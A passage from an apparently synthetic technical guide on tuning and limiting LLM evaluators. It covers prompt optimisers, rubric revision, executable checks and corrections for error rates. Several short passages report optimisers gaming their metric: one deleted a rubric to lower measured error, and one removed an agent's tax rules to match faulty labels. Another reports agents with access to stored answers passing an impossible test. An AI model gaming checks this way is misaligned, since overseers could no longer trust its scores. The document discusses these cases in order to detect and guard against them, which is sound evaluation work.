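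The reviewer then reads the log of each run in which the two verdicts differ and looks for where the evaluator went wrong. There are five possibilities.

| Divergence | What the log contains | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | No action that could have revealed the defect | Add a required exploration path: something the evaluator must try before it gives a verdict |
| Looked and missed | An action that exposed the defect, but no mention of the defect | Name what the evaluator should check after that action, or give it clearer evidence |
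| Found and excused | A description of the defect, followed by a pass | State which consequences make a defect serious, or add a worked failure case |
| False alarm | A reported defect that the reviewer can't reproduce or doesn't consider a defect | Narrow the criterion, or require a second attempt before a fail |
| Human error | Evidence that the evaluator was right | Correct the reviewer's verdict and leave the prompt alone |

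The first two rows differ in whether the evaluator's action could have exposed the defect. In the recipe app whose shopping list empties on reload, an evaluator that reloads the page before adding any recipes has not really looked, because the list would be empty anyway. If it adds recipes, reloads and takes a screenshot of an empty list without commenting on it, it has looked and missed the defect. The reviewer should also check whether the evaluator took the screenshot before the page had finished loading. If so, the remedy is to make the evaluator wait, and more instructions about shopping lists won't help.

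Human errors matter because a developer who overlooks them will tune the evaluator to repeat them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises correcting or setting aside clear mistakes, whether a person or a model made them, and revising the prompt when the model systematically misreads the instructions. Anthropic's guide to evals defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so if two people who know the product disagree about a build, they need to settle the criterion before anyone blames the evaluator.

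After sorting the divergences, the reviewer counts them and starts with the most frequent kind. An edit for every isolated mistake would produce a long prompt full of special cases. According to Prabaker and Wilson, Anthropic aimed to capture weaknesses that recur in the model, so that the lessons would carry over to other projects. Making one edit at a time also helps, because if two go in together and the false alarm rate rises, the developer won't know which one to undo.

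Finally, the developer reruns the evaluator on stored cases. The cases must include the apps themselves, not just the logs, because the new prompt may lead the evaluator to click on different things. They should also include good apps, since a stricter evaluator may fail those too.

One rerun per case isn't enough, because an evaluator may return different verdicts on the same app. If it excuses a certain defect half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing the app on the next run even if an edit has no effect. The chance of three fails in a row is 12.5%, and of five in a row about 3%. *A Methodological Guide* recommends recording the date, prompt version and agreement figures for every round, which helps to distinguish real improvement from chance variation. To estimate how the evaluator will do on new work, the developer needs a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in the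 edits.

### A constructed example: the booking form

The following example is invented, including its results. A generator builds a form for booking rooms, and an evaluator tests it with this prompt:

> Test the booking form the way a user would. Fail it if you find serious bugs. Don't fail it for minor issues.

The evaluator passes the form. The reviewer, who tried the form before reading the log, has failed it because it accepts an end date before the start date. The log contains these lines:

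```
Action:   Set start to 14 June and end to 10 June. Click "Book".
Observed: "Booking confirmed, 14 June to 10 June."
Finding:  The form accepts an end date before the start date.
          Users are unlikely to do this, so it is unlikely to matter.
Verdict:  Pass
```

The evaluator tried the right action, saw the result and described the defect correctly, but then excused it. More testing would not have changed the verdict, because the error was in the last sentence of the finding, where the evaluator treated a rare mistake as harmless. The reviewer cares that the system now contains a booking nobody can honour, and that a guest who mistyped a date has a confirmation for it.

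One possible edit is "Be stricter", but this would apply equally to uneven spacing and could produce false alarms. Another is "Fail any form that accepts an end date before the start date", which would fix this form and probably little else. The reviewer instead adds a sentence that gives the reason for the verdict and uses the dates as an example:

> Test the booking form the way a user would. Fail it if you find serious bugs. Accepting a booking that nobody could honour, such as one that ends before it starts, is always a serious bug, however rarely users might enter it. Don't fail the form for minor issues.

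On the next run, the evaluator enters the same dates and reaches a different conclusion:

```
Finding:  The form confirms a booking from 14 June to 10 June.
          Nobody could honour this booking. Serious bug.
Verdict:  Fail
```

The reviewer checks that the evaluator failed the form for the right reason, then runs both prompts three times on each of six stored forms.

| Stored form | Reviewer's verdict | Runs failed, old prompt | Runs failed, new prompt |
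|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an end date before the start date | Fail | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accepts dates in the past | Fail | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Loses the booking when the page reloads | Fail | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lets two people book the same room at once | Fail | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Allows a meeting to start and end on the same day | Pass | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Has uneven spacing between fields | Pass | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

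The edit also works for dates in the past, though the new sentence doesn't mention them. The evaluator now fails the four bad forms in 9 of 12 runs, up from 4. But it has also started to fail a good form, the one for booking meeting rooms, apparently because it treats a booking that starts and ends on the same day as having no duration. The reviewer adds "A booking may start and end on the same day" and reruns all six forms. The meeting-room form then passes all three runs, and the other results stay the same.

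The evaluator still misses the double booking. Its logs show that it never opened a second browser window to test for one, so no rule about severity will help. When it tests the booking form, it needs an instruction to try booking one room from two windows.

### Results from tuning by hand

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluator's agreement with people before and after a revision of its rubric. GUIDE trains a language model to facilitate online discussions among three people. After each message, the facilitator decides whether to speak and what to say. The evaluator is a judge that compares two possible actions at the same point in a conversation and picks the better one. GUIDE uses these choices to revise the facilitator's written rules. The judge only reads text and doesn't operate anything, but it has the same role as Rajasekaran's evaluator,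 whose critiques identified what the generator should change.

The researchers chose 50 decision points and recruited 20 people to compare the two actions at each. Every point received four votes, and an action needed at least three to count as preferred. With the first rubric, the judge's agreement with the panel had a kappa of only 0.29.

Liu and colleagues studied the cases of agreement and disagreement and found that the annotators assessed the state of the discussion before they assessed the facilitator. A comment that would help a confused group might interrupt a productive one. The new rubric makes the judge assess the discussion first too, by assigning it to one of six states, such as "stalled", "confused" or "productive", and quoting evidence for the choice. The judge then scores the facilitator's timing according to what that state calls for.

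The new rubric also limits the scores of facilitator comments that have certain faults. A comment that misdescribes the discussion can score at most 2 out of 5, and one that announces a decision the group hasn't made can score at most 3, however good the rest of the comment is. Like the extra sentence in the booking-form prompt, these limits specify faults that the evaluator may not excuse.

Kappa rose to 0.70, and raw agreement reached 80% (40 of the 50 points). The judge's ten remaining errors all came on points where fewer than three of the four annotators had voted the same way. The judge matched an individual annotator's vote 66% of the time, while two annotators matched each other only 47% of the time.

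However, Liu and colleagues appear to have used the same 50 points to revise the rubric and to test it. They describe the disagreements that guided the new rubric and then report agreement "over the 50 points", without mentioning a second labelled set. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those conversations. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 40 matches out of 50 is roughly 67% to 89%. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* took the safer course of tuning its judge on one set of 540 cases and labelling another 108 to check the result.

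GUIDE also shows the risk of using an untuned evaluator to improve other work. When Liu and colleagues used the first judge to train the facilitator, the system wrote itself a rule to intervene after a set number of participant messages. No annotator had endorsed a fixed schedule. Under the revised rubric, the judge must not score timing by how long the facilitator has been silent, which suggests that the first judge had been doing so. A consistent bias like this can do more harm than random errors, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, because it pushes every revision in the same direction. In a web-testing harness, an evaluator that always excused missing input checks could similarly teach the generator to leave them out.

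Husain's 2024 guide reports a quicker success. He helped Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, build a judge for a feature that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert, marked queries as good or bad and explained why, and Husain edited the judge's prompt by hand to bring its verdicts closer to Carter's. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of queries. About half of the queries were bad, so if the judge also marked about half as bad, 90% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.8.

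That figure may be too high, because the spreadsheet Husain sent to Carter already contained the judge's verdict and critique for each query. Carter said that reading the critiques made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. This is a benefit of the process, but it means that Carter's verdicts may have shifted towards the judge's while the judge was being adjusted to match his. If Carter had recorded his verdicts before seeing the judge's, Husain could have measured how much each of them changed.

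*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of the labour involved. Their Universal Verifier reads the actions and screenshots from an agent's run and decides whether the agent completed its task. A human expert spent three weeks trying 32 versions and raised the verifier's kappa with human labels from close to zero to about 0.7. Like the figure for GUIDE, this may be somewhat too high, since the expert used agreement with human labels to decide which changes to keep.

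About half of the gain came from better rubrics, and changes in wording alone might not have fixed some of the faults. For example, the verifier originally wrote each task's rubric and scored the run in the same step, which led it to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The expert split these into two steps, so that the verifier wrote the rubric before receiving the run. Someone had to notice that the criteria were following the agent's behaviour to think of this change.

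Rosset and colleagues also had an automated research agent tune the evaluator. Starting from nothing, it ran as many experiments as the expert in about a day, but its kappa levelled off at around 0.55. It made small, cautious edits and missed the larger design changes that had helped the expert most. This result supports tuning by hand, although it compares only one expert with one agent. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it raised kappa above the expert's peak.

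## The case for letting software revise the evaluator's prompt

Someone who tunes an evaluator by hand reads a sample of its logs and tries a few wordings. In the running example, software can try hundreds of wordings, have a model diagnose all 18 of the evaluator's wrong passes after every edit, and start again whenever the developer switches to a new model.

A developer may need to tune the prompt again even if the model stays the same, because the work being graded can change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting drop in agreement with people "judge drift". For example, if the generator stops losing data on reload and starts making subtler mistakes, a prompt that worked last month may no longer catch much.

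### How a prompt optimiser works

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for the wording that scores best on some measure. For an evaluator, the measure is usually agreement with human labels, and the search is a loop:

1. Run the evaluator on builds that a person has graded.
2. Give a second model the current prompt and some of the divergences, with the person's reasons if there are any, and ask it what went wrong.
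3. Have that model propose a revised prompt.
4. Run the evaluator again with the revised prompt.
5. Keep the revision if agreement has risen, discard it if not, and return to step 2.

Most of the recent studies use GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. GEPA saves money by first trying each revision on a small batch of cases. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), a revision has to beat the prompt it came from on that batch before GEPA runs it on the full validation set. *WER is Unaware* (2025) used batches of only three cases to tune a judge of transcription errors in medical conversations.

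GEPA also keeps several prompts in play. Suppose it has three, with these results on four recipe apps:

| App | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List empties on reload | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Quantities don't add up | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Deleted recipe stays on the list | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No defect | Right | Right | Right |

Prompt A has the best total, but only prompt B gets the deleted recipe right. GEPA would keep both as starting points for further edits, since a later prompt may combine their strengths. It would drop prompt C, because A is right on every case that C is. The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to this rule of dropping a prompt only when another does at least as well on every case and better on some.

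Another optimiser, Rubric Synthesis, has a model write twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. It then keeps the best of the thirteen, counting the current rubric. Kleinkop and colleagues, who built it, also tested two optimisers that leave the instructions alone and search for the best set of graded examples to add to the prompt.

Rerunning the evaluator is the expensive step. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar loop used to improve an agent on 100 contract cases. Diagnosing faults and drafting and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for), while running the cases took about 45 million. An evaluator agent makes this step even slower because it has to use the app again under each new prompt. At five minutes a test, 500 tests would take about 42 hours if run one after another.

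### Gains on held-out cases

The bank Nubank has used GEPA on judges that check its customer-support agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes judges for conversations about bank cards that haven't arrived. Three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their verdicts in writing, and the majority verdict counted as correct. GEPA then revised the prompts of a small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, while a stronger model, GPT-5.1, diagnosed the errors using the analysts' explanations. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on the 30% of conversations that GEPA had not used.

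| What the judge checks | Labelled cases | Always giving the commoner verdict | Short hand-written prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of card-delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The 15-point gain on card-delivery data is the most convincing, because it was measured on about 245 test conversations. The gain on customer input is larger, at 20 points, but it comes from only about 27 conversations. The judge using the GEPA prompt was right on about 24 of them, while a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have been right on 21.

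Gupta and colleagues call their starting point "manual prompt engineering", but it was a brief set of instructions. Their results show that GEPA can beat a first draft, which is much easier than beating a prompt that an expert has revised for weeks.

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared GEPA with more careful hand-written prompts. They built six judges, each to find one kind of error in a research agent's logs. Each judge's prompt started as a general definition of its task. In one version, people added a description of the agent and one or two worked examples. In another, GEPA revised the general prompt.

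With only the definition, the judge of logical consistency caught 57.9% of the errors that experts had annotated in 59 held-out logs. It caught 83.6% with the hand-written additions and 88.8% after GEPA. For the judge of plan quality, the figures were 33.3%, 52.4% and 76.2%, but the test logs contained only 14 errors of that kind, so GEPA's gain over the hand-written version is about three errors. On logs from a coding agent, GEPA raised the share of logical errors caught from 49.8% with the definition alone to 83.1%.

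These figures count only the errors caught, and the comparison of prompts doesn't include false alarms, so a judge that simply flagged more problems would also have improved. Another model decided whether each flagged problem matched an annotated error, and it was stricter than human reviewers. With the same prompt, the judge of tool use caught 78.6% of the errors according to that model and 96.9% according to the reviewers.

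A third result is too small to be strong evidence. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an optimiser added labelled examples from 20 cases to a judge's prompt, and the judge's average agreement with people on 10 other cases rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

Other studies found little or no gain. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to try to bring the grades given by Qwen3-32B, an open model, closer to physicians' grades on answers to clinical cases. GEPA did not consistently improve agreement, which fell from 72% to 63% on one task. Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, raised agreement on all five tasks by 4 to 15 points with the same graded examples. The examples therefore contained useful information that GEPA did not get into the prompt, or that the model could not use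 in that form.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) also reports small effects for small open models. GEPA changed the agreement scores of six models by at most 0.06 on two datasets, one about ethical disputes and one about hate speech. Optimisation may work better on stronger judges because they can follow longer and more detailed instructions, but none of these studies tests that explanation directly. These studies all tuned judges that read text or logs, so they don't show how well an optimiser would work with an evaluator that operates an app.

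### Repeating the work when the cases change

Kleinkop and colleagues tested how well optimisers handle drift. Their judges rated 500 replies from online-shop chatbots, one after another, on a scale from 1 to 5. At six points, an optimiser revised the prompt using only replies that the judge had already rated, so the next replies were always new to it. After reply 214, the mix of high- and low-scoring replies changed abruptly. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score.

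The revised prompts sometimes fitted the old replies too closely. In the runs that began with low-scoring replies, one version of Rubric Synthesis, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, had 58% less error than the untuned prompt just before the replies changed, 12% more just after, and 25% less by the last stretch. All twelve combinations of judge and optimiser that Kleinkop and colleagues tested for drift ended up better than the untuned prompt, though most did not regain their earlier lead. No optimiser was best for both judges.

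Revising the prompt in response to recent error, with a window of 20 replies, worked better than revising it on a schedule. Overall error for the same version of Rubric Synthesis fell from 0.53 to 0.47. But the program could measure recent error only because it immediately received a human score for every reply, and a developer who could get those scores would have little need for an LLM judge. In practice, the program can repeat the editing on its own, but someone has to keep supplying newly graded cases.

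### Rewriting the rubric without human labels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to do without the labels. If several judges reach different verdicts when applying the same rubric clause, the clause may be ambiguous, and clearer wording might make the judges agree more with people as well as with each other.

The panel had five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One of the Claude judges, Opus 5.5, also served as the editor. The editor split each rubric into single clauses, unless the benchmark already provided them. Every judge then marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable on a set of development cases and gave a short reason.

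Five judges form ten pairs, so if three pass a clause and two fail it, 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree. Han and Kim averaged this rate of disagreement over the development cases and selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of the clauses in a rubric. The editor rewrote each selected clause after reading the judges' reasons and the cases they had disagreed on. If the judges had unanimously passed some development cases and unanimously failed others, the procedure attached up to two pairs of these cases as examples.

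Almost any edit that adds examples might increase agreement, so Han and Kim needed a control. They randomly chose the same number of clauses from the unselected ones and had the editor rewrite them with the same instructions and rule for examples. If both sets of edits had the same effect, finding the disputed clauses would have been pointless.

They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have rated, they used Kendall's tau to measure the judges' agreement with people. Tau is 1 when two graders put the summaries in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The other two datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, required different measures of agreement with people, so the values in the last column of this table can't be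 compared across rows.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, change from original rubric | Agreement among judges, difference from random-clause control | Agreement with people, change from original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR (chatbot dialogues) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while random edits produced almost none of that gain. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval for that change, −0.037 to 0.021, is consistent with a small gain or a small loss.

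Neither of the other datasets showed an effect by the criteria that Han and Kim had set in advance. The fall of 0.023 on HealthBench is not significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. The editor had changed only 5 of the 34 HealthBench criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the test cases, and none of them had received examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well about several of the qualities they rated, which left less room for improvement.

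Han and Kim's explanation for the SummEval result is that disagreement among judges reveals an ambiguity but not which reading the human graders intended. Suppose the recipe app's rubric requires that "the shopping list covers the week's meals", and the judges split over an app that leaves out salt and oil. If an editor changed the rubric to require every ingredient, the judges would agree to fail the app, but the person who wrote the rubric may think people don't need a reminder to buy salt.

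The method also can't find a mistake that all the judges share. In a preliminary test, one criterion required that an answer ask no follow-up questions. Two of the five judges passed an answer made up entirely of such questions, although one of them correctly explained that it should fail. If the other three had also passed it, the method would have had no disagreement to detect.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the graders' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This would be a good use of a reviewer's limited time, though they have not tested it.

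Their result also affects how much weight to give other signs of a clearer rubric. Gupta and colleagues found that kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745 on one check after GEPA revised the prompt, but accuracy against the analysts' labels is better evidence that the judge improved. Jia and colleagues used another optimiser to make judges score the same log consistently, but a judge could be perfectly consistent by giving every log the same score.

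### Six rounds of rewriting and a deleted rubric

Even with reference labels, repeatedly rewriting the prompt may achieve little. Wahi's judge rated the code quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi compared the judge's scores with reference scores, analysed the mismatches and changed the prompt.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
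|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caps on the score for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Caps on the score for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 targeted known weaknesses, including leniency, but exact agreement never rose above the baseline. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric and only reversed the output order, so the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that a model that gives its score first will then write reasons to justify it.

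The percentages make the gain look larger than it is. With 54 directories, the first five rounds produced between 23 and 25 exact matches and the sixth produced 28, three more than the baseline. Each figure comes from a single run, although Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most. The final prompt also kept the earlier edits, so the table doesn't show how the new order would have affected the original rubric. Even so, changing the order is easy enough to try before any rewriting.

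The reference scores are a bigger problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. So for most of the set, the table measures whether one model agrees with another.

This also complicates a finding about overfitting, which means fitting the tuning cases at the expense of new ones. Wahi tuned the judge on 15 directories and reached 80% exact agreement on them, but only 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 are the ones the engineers scored, as the description suggests, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The gap could mean that the prompt had overfitted or that the model's labels differ from the engineers', and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

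An early prototype of the loop failed more severely when the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria left, the judge returned prose without the expected scores, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each one. Mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the placeholder as the best rubric. A person found the mistake when auditing the result.

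In an invented example, people score four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's mean absolute error is (2 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.25. Giving all four a 3 reduces the error to 0.5, but those scores don't distinguish better code from worse. A kappa of 0 would have exposed the problem, and so would a program that reported missing scores as failures.

Wahi concludes that fixed checks should be able to overrule a judge. This proposal is more about limiting the judge's authority than tuning the judge. The lesson for prompt optimisation is that a higher score can come from a fault in the measurement.

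### What the software needs from people

The optimiser first needs human labels, preferably with reasons. If a person fails a recipe app that the evaluator passed but gives no reason, the label doesn't identify which defect the optimiser should look for. The log won't show the defect either if the evaluator never reloaded the page. Gupta and colleagues say a few hundred good labels are enough for a useful judge.

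Someone also has to check the labels, because an optimiser treats them as correct. In another of Wahi's loops, which improved an agent for reviewing contracts, a software fault had marked contracts without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged these contracts, and the optimiser deleted the agent's tax rules to make it agree with the labels.

People also need to set aside a held-out set, since trying many prompts produces some high scores by luck. Suppose that thirteen candidate prompts would each agree with a person on 80% of builds in the long run, and that their errors are independent. On a test of 20 builds, the expected number of agreements for the best of them is

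20 − Σ F(k)¹³, summed over k = 0 to 19,

where F(k) is the probability that one prompt agrees on k builds or fewer. This comes to about 18.7, so the winner appears to agree on 93% of builds although it is no better than the rest. Real prompts tend to make the same errors, which makes the effect smaller, but it doesn't disappear. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimiser called SkillOpt raised a model's score on mathematics problems from 0.78 to 0.84 on the problems used to select edits. On separate test problems, the gain was 0.4 percentage points.

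The annotation system in *CALICO* (2026) runs the first and final prompts on a held-out set only once, after the optimiser has finished. It also checks whether any validation or test cases appear word for word in the final prompt.

Finally, someone has to read the edits. A program can check that a rubric is still there and contains no test cases, but it can't easily tell whether a new rule is true. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length, which may come from a professional standard, or which the optimiser may have inferred from three failing cases that happened to exceed it. The wording could be the same either way, so only someone who knows the field, or can look up the standard, can tell whether to keep the rule.

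## The case for giving the evaluator less authority

None of the tuning described so far removed all of an evaluator's errors. Three weeks of expert work brought Rosset and colleagues' verifier to a kappa of about 0.7, and Rajasekaran's tuned evaluator still missed bugs. Another response to leniency is to accept that some will remain and limit what the evaluator's verdict can decide. Wahi argues that an LLM judge should be "demoted from oracle to advisor", with its verdict as one input among several.

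In one of Wahi's cases, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that had live login credentials written into its code and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified how the code handled errors but misinterpreted it, so a prompt telling it to look harder would not have helped. Wahi, whose attempts to rewrite a rubric had failed, suspects that instructions can never fully solve this problem. One set of failed rewrites can't establish that, but the case for limiting the evaluator's authority requires only that a developer can't be sure the prompt has removed all the leniency.

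### Letting a program overrule the evaluator

An executable check is a program with a fixed condition for passing. For the recipe app, it could add two recipes that each need 100 g of butter, reload the page and look for one line reading 200 g. If the list is empty, the build fails, whether the evaluator would have missed the defect or noticed it and excused it. Prompt edits have to correct those two faults separately.

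Some checks use the app as a customer would, and others inspect its stored data. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, which looks in a shop's stored data to confirm that an order exists instead of relying on the confirmation page.

Suppose a developer runs the reload check on the 100 builds in the running example, and 10 of the 18 bad builds that the evaluator passed lose their lists. Failing those 10 as well raises the catch rate from 12 in 30 to 22 in 30 (73%). A build must now pass both the check and the evaluator. Adding such a check can't lower the catch rate, but it can raise the false alarm rate if the check wrongly rejects good builds.

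Checks are wrong fairly often. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The butter check would also wrongly reject an app that lists "0.2 kg". The developer can avoid this by making the check convert units, or by stating in the original request that the list must use grams.

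Wahi's rule is that a model's approval can never override a mechanical rejection. He applies it to a loop that revises an agent's prompt and reverses any edit that lowers the pass rate. An edit has to pass some simple checks, such as a limit on the number of examples it adds, and then get a model's approval before the loop tries it.

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. The best evidence for his rule is the six edits that the model approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The model could read an edit but couldn't predict how the agent would behave with it. An LLM judge still kept some authority, because it decided which cases passed in several of the test suites.

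The other seven are less convincing. Two edits added more examples than the check allowed but stayed within the limit in the optimiser's own instructions. Another was the deleted rubric, which, by Wahi's own account, a person had found during an audit. Three edits told the agent to read files or run commands. The last rejection involved a test case that no honest agent could pass, because its expected answer was a mistake. Agents with access to stored answers passed it anyway and scored 100% on the suite, compared with 68.1% without that access. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

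Wahi lists leniency as only partly solved, and he has not measured how much his safeguards reduce it. He proposes, but hasn't tested, having the judge decide only whether a defect exists and letting a fixed rule cap the score. A confirmed critical memory leak, for example, would cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5. This would limit how far the judge could excuse a defect it had found, but it wouldn't reduce the number of defects the judge misses.

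### Correcting the failure rate

A developer who wants to know how many builds are bad, rather than which ones, can correct the evaluator's total. As before, c is the catch rate, f the false alarm rate, x the true share of bad builds and y the share that the evaluator fails. Solving y = c·x + f·(1 − x) for x gives

x = (y − f) / (c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, together with a confidence interval.

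Suppose the evaluator in the running example fails 10% of a large new batch. With a catch rate of 40% and no false alarms, the estimated share of bad builds is 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. But the catch rate was measured on only 30 bad builds, of which the evaluator failed 12, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. The true share of bad builds could therefore be anywhere from about 17% to 41%.

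The false alarm rate is uncertain too, since an evaluator that wrongly fails 2% of good builds could easily raise no false alarms in 70 of them. Lee and colleagues' interval allows for errors in both rates and runs from about 12% to 34% for these counts. Narrowing it takes more human labels. They calculate that an interval 10 points wide needs about 200 labels for an evaluator that has a 70% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate and passes 30% of the work.

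With that many labels, it may be better to ignore the evaluator. Lee and colleagues compare using human labels to measure the evaluator's error rates and correct for them with using the same number of labels to grade a sample of the new batch directly. For the evaluator in the running example, direct grading is always better. If 25% of builds are bad, the corrected estimate has twice the variance of direct grading, even when the evaluator grades an unlimited number of builds. An evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad builds must be right on at least 85% of each before the correction can be better than direct grading. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

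The correction saves more work if the developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of bad builds changes, as long as the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. A new generator can change the catch rate, for example by making subtler mistakes. If 40% of its builds are bad and the evaluator catches only 20% of those, the evaluator fails 8% of all builds, and a correction with the old catch rate estimates that 20% are bad. The developer would conclude that the share of bad builds had fallen from 25% to 20%, when it had risen to 40%.

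Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real judges when comparing answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), where J is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate.

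Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true figure. Fiedler advises researchers to report a judge's error rates for each model separately, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A comparison can pass this check and still give the wrong result. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was within sampling error, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level.

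Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. If 25 builds in 100 are bad and the evaluator has failed 10 of them, the other 15 are among the 90 it passed, and the formula can't show which ones they are. A corrected average may be enough for a team choosing between two generators, but a generator that has to repair its own app needs feedback on what is wrong with that app.

### Translating the evaluator's scores

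A developer can also adjust each score. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear mapping from a judge's labels to a person's, using up to 100 graded examples for each task. The mapping treats each label as a separate category, so it works like a lookup table. If people most often give a 2 to work that the judge gives a 4, the mapping changes every 4 to a 2.

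The mapping raised agreement with people by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three models, all from 2024 or earlier. About four-fifths of that average comes from two tasks on which the judges initially had almost no agreement with people. In one of them, a nurse labelled many cases "not medical" where the models tended to choose "non-serious", and the mapping raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%. Most of the other gains were much smaller, and agreement fell slightly in a few cases.

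The mapping is useful when a judge sorts work much as people do but uses the labels differently. It doesn't help the pass/fail evaluator in the running example. The person passed 70 of the 88 builds that the evaluator passed, so the lookup table would leave every "pass" unchanged. The mapping could help more if the evaluator scored builds from 1 to 10, but only if bad builds tended to get lower scores than good ones.

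### Letting the evaluator answer "Unknown"

Anthropic recommends telling a model grader to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. The evaluator with only one user account, for instance, could return "Unknown" for the sharing feature instead of passing it, which would send the build to a person.

Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, which depends on how many of the evaluator's errors fall among the cases it marks "Unknown". Suppose it answers "Unknown" for 20 of the 88 builds it would have passed, and 10 of those 20 are bad. If a person grades the 20 and finds all 10, the evaluator and the person together catch 22 of the 30 bad builds. Grading a random 20 of the 88 instead would bring the total to only about 16. If the "Unknown" cases contain no more bad builds than a random sample of the same size, the "Unknown" answers don't help the person find bad builds. A developer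 can test for this on builds that a person has already graded.

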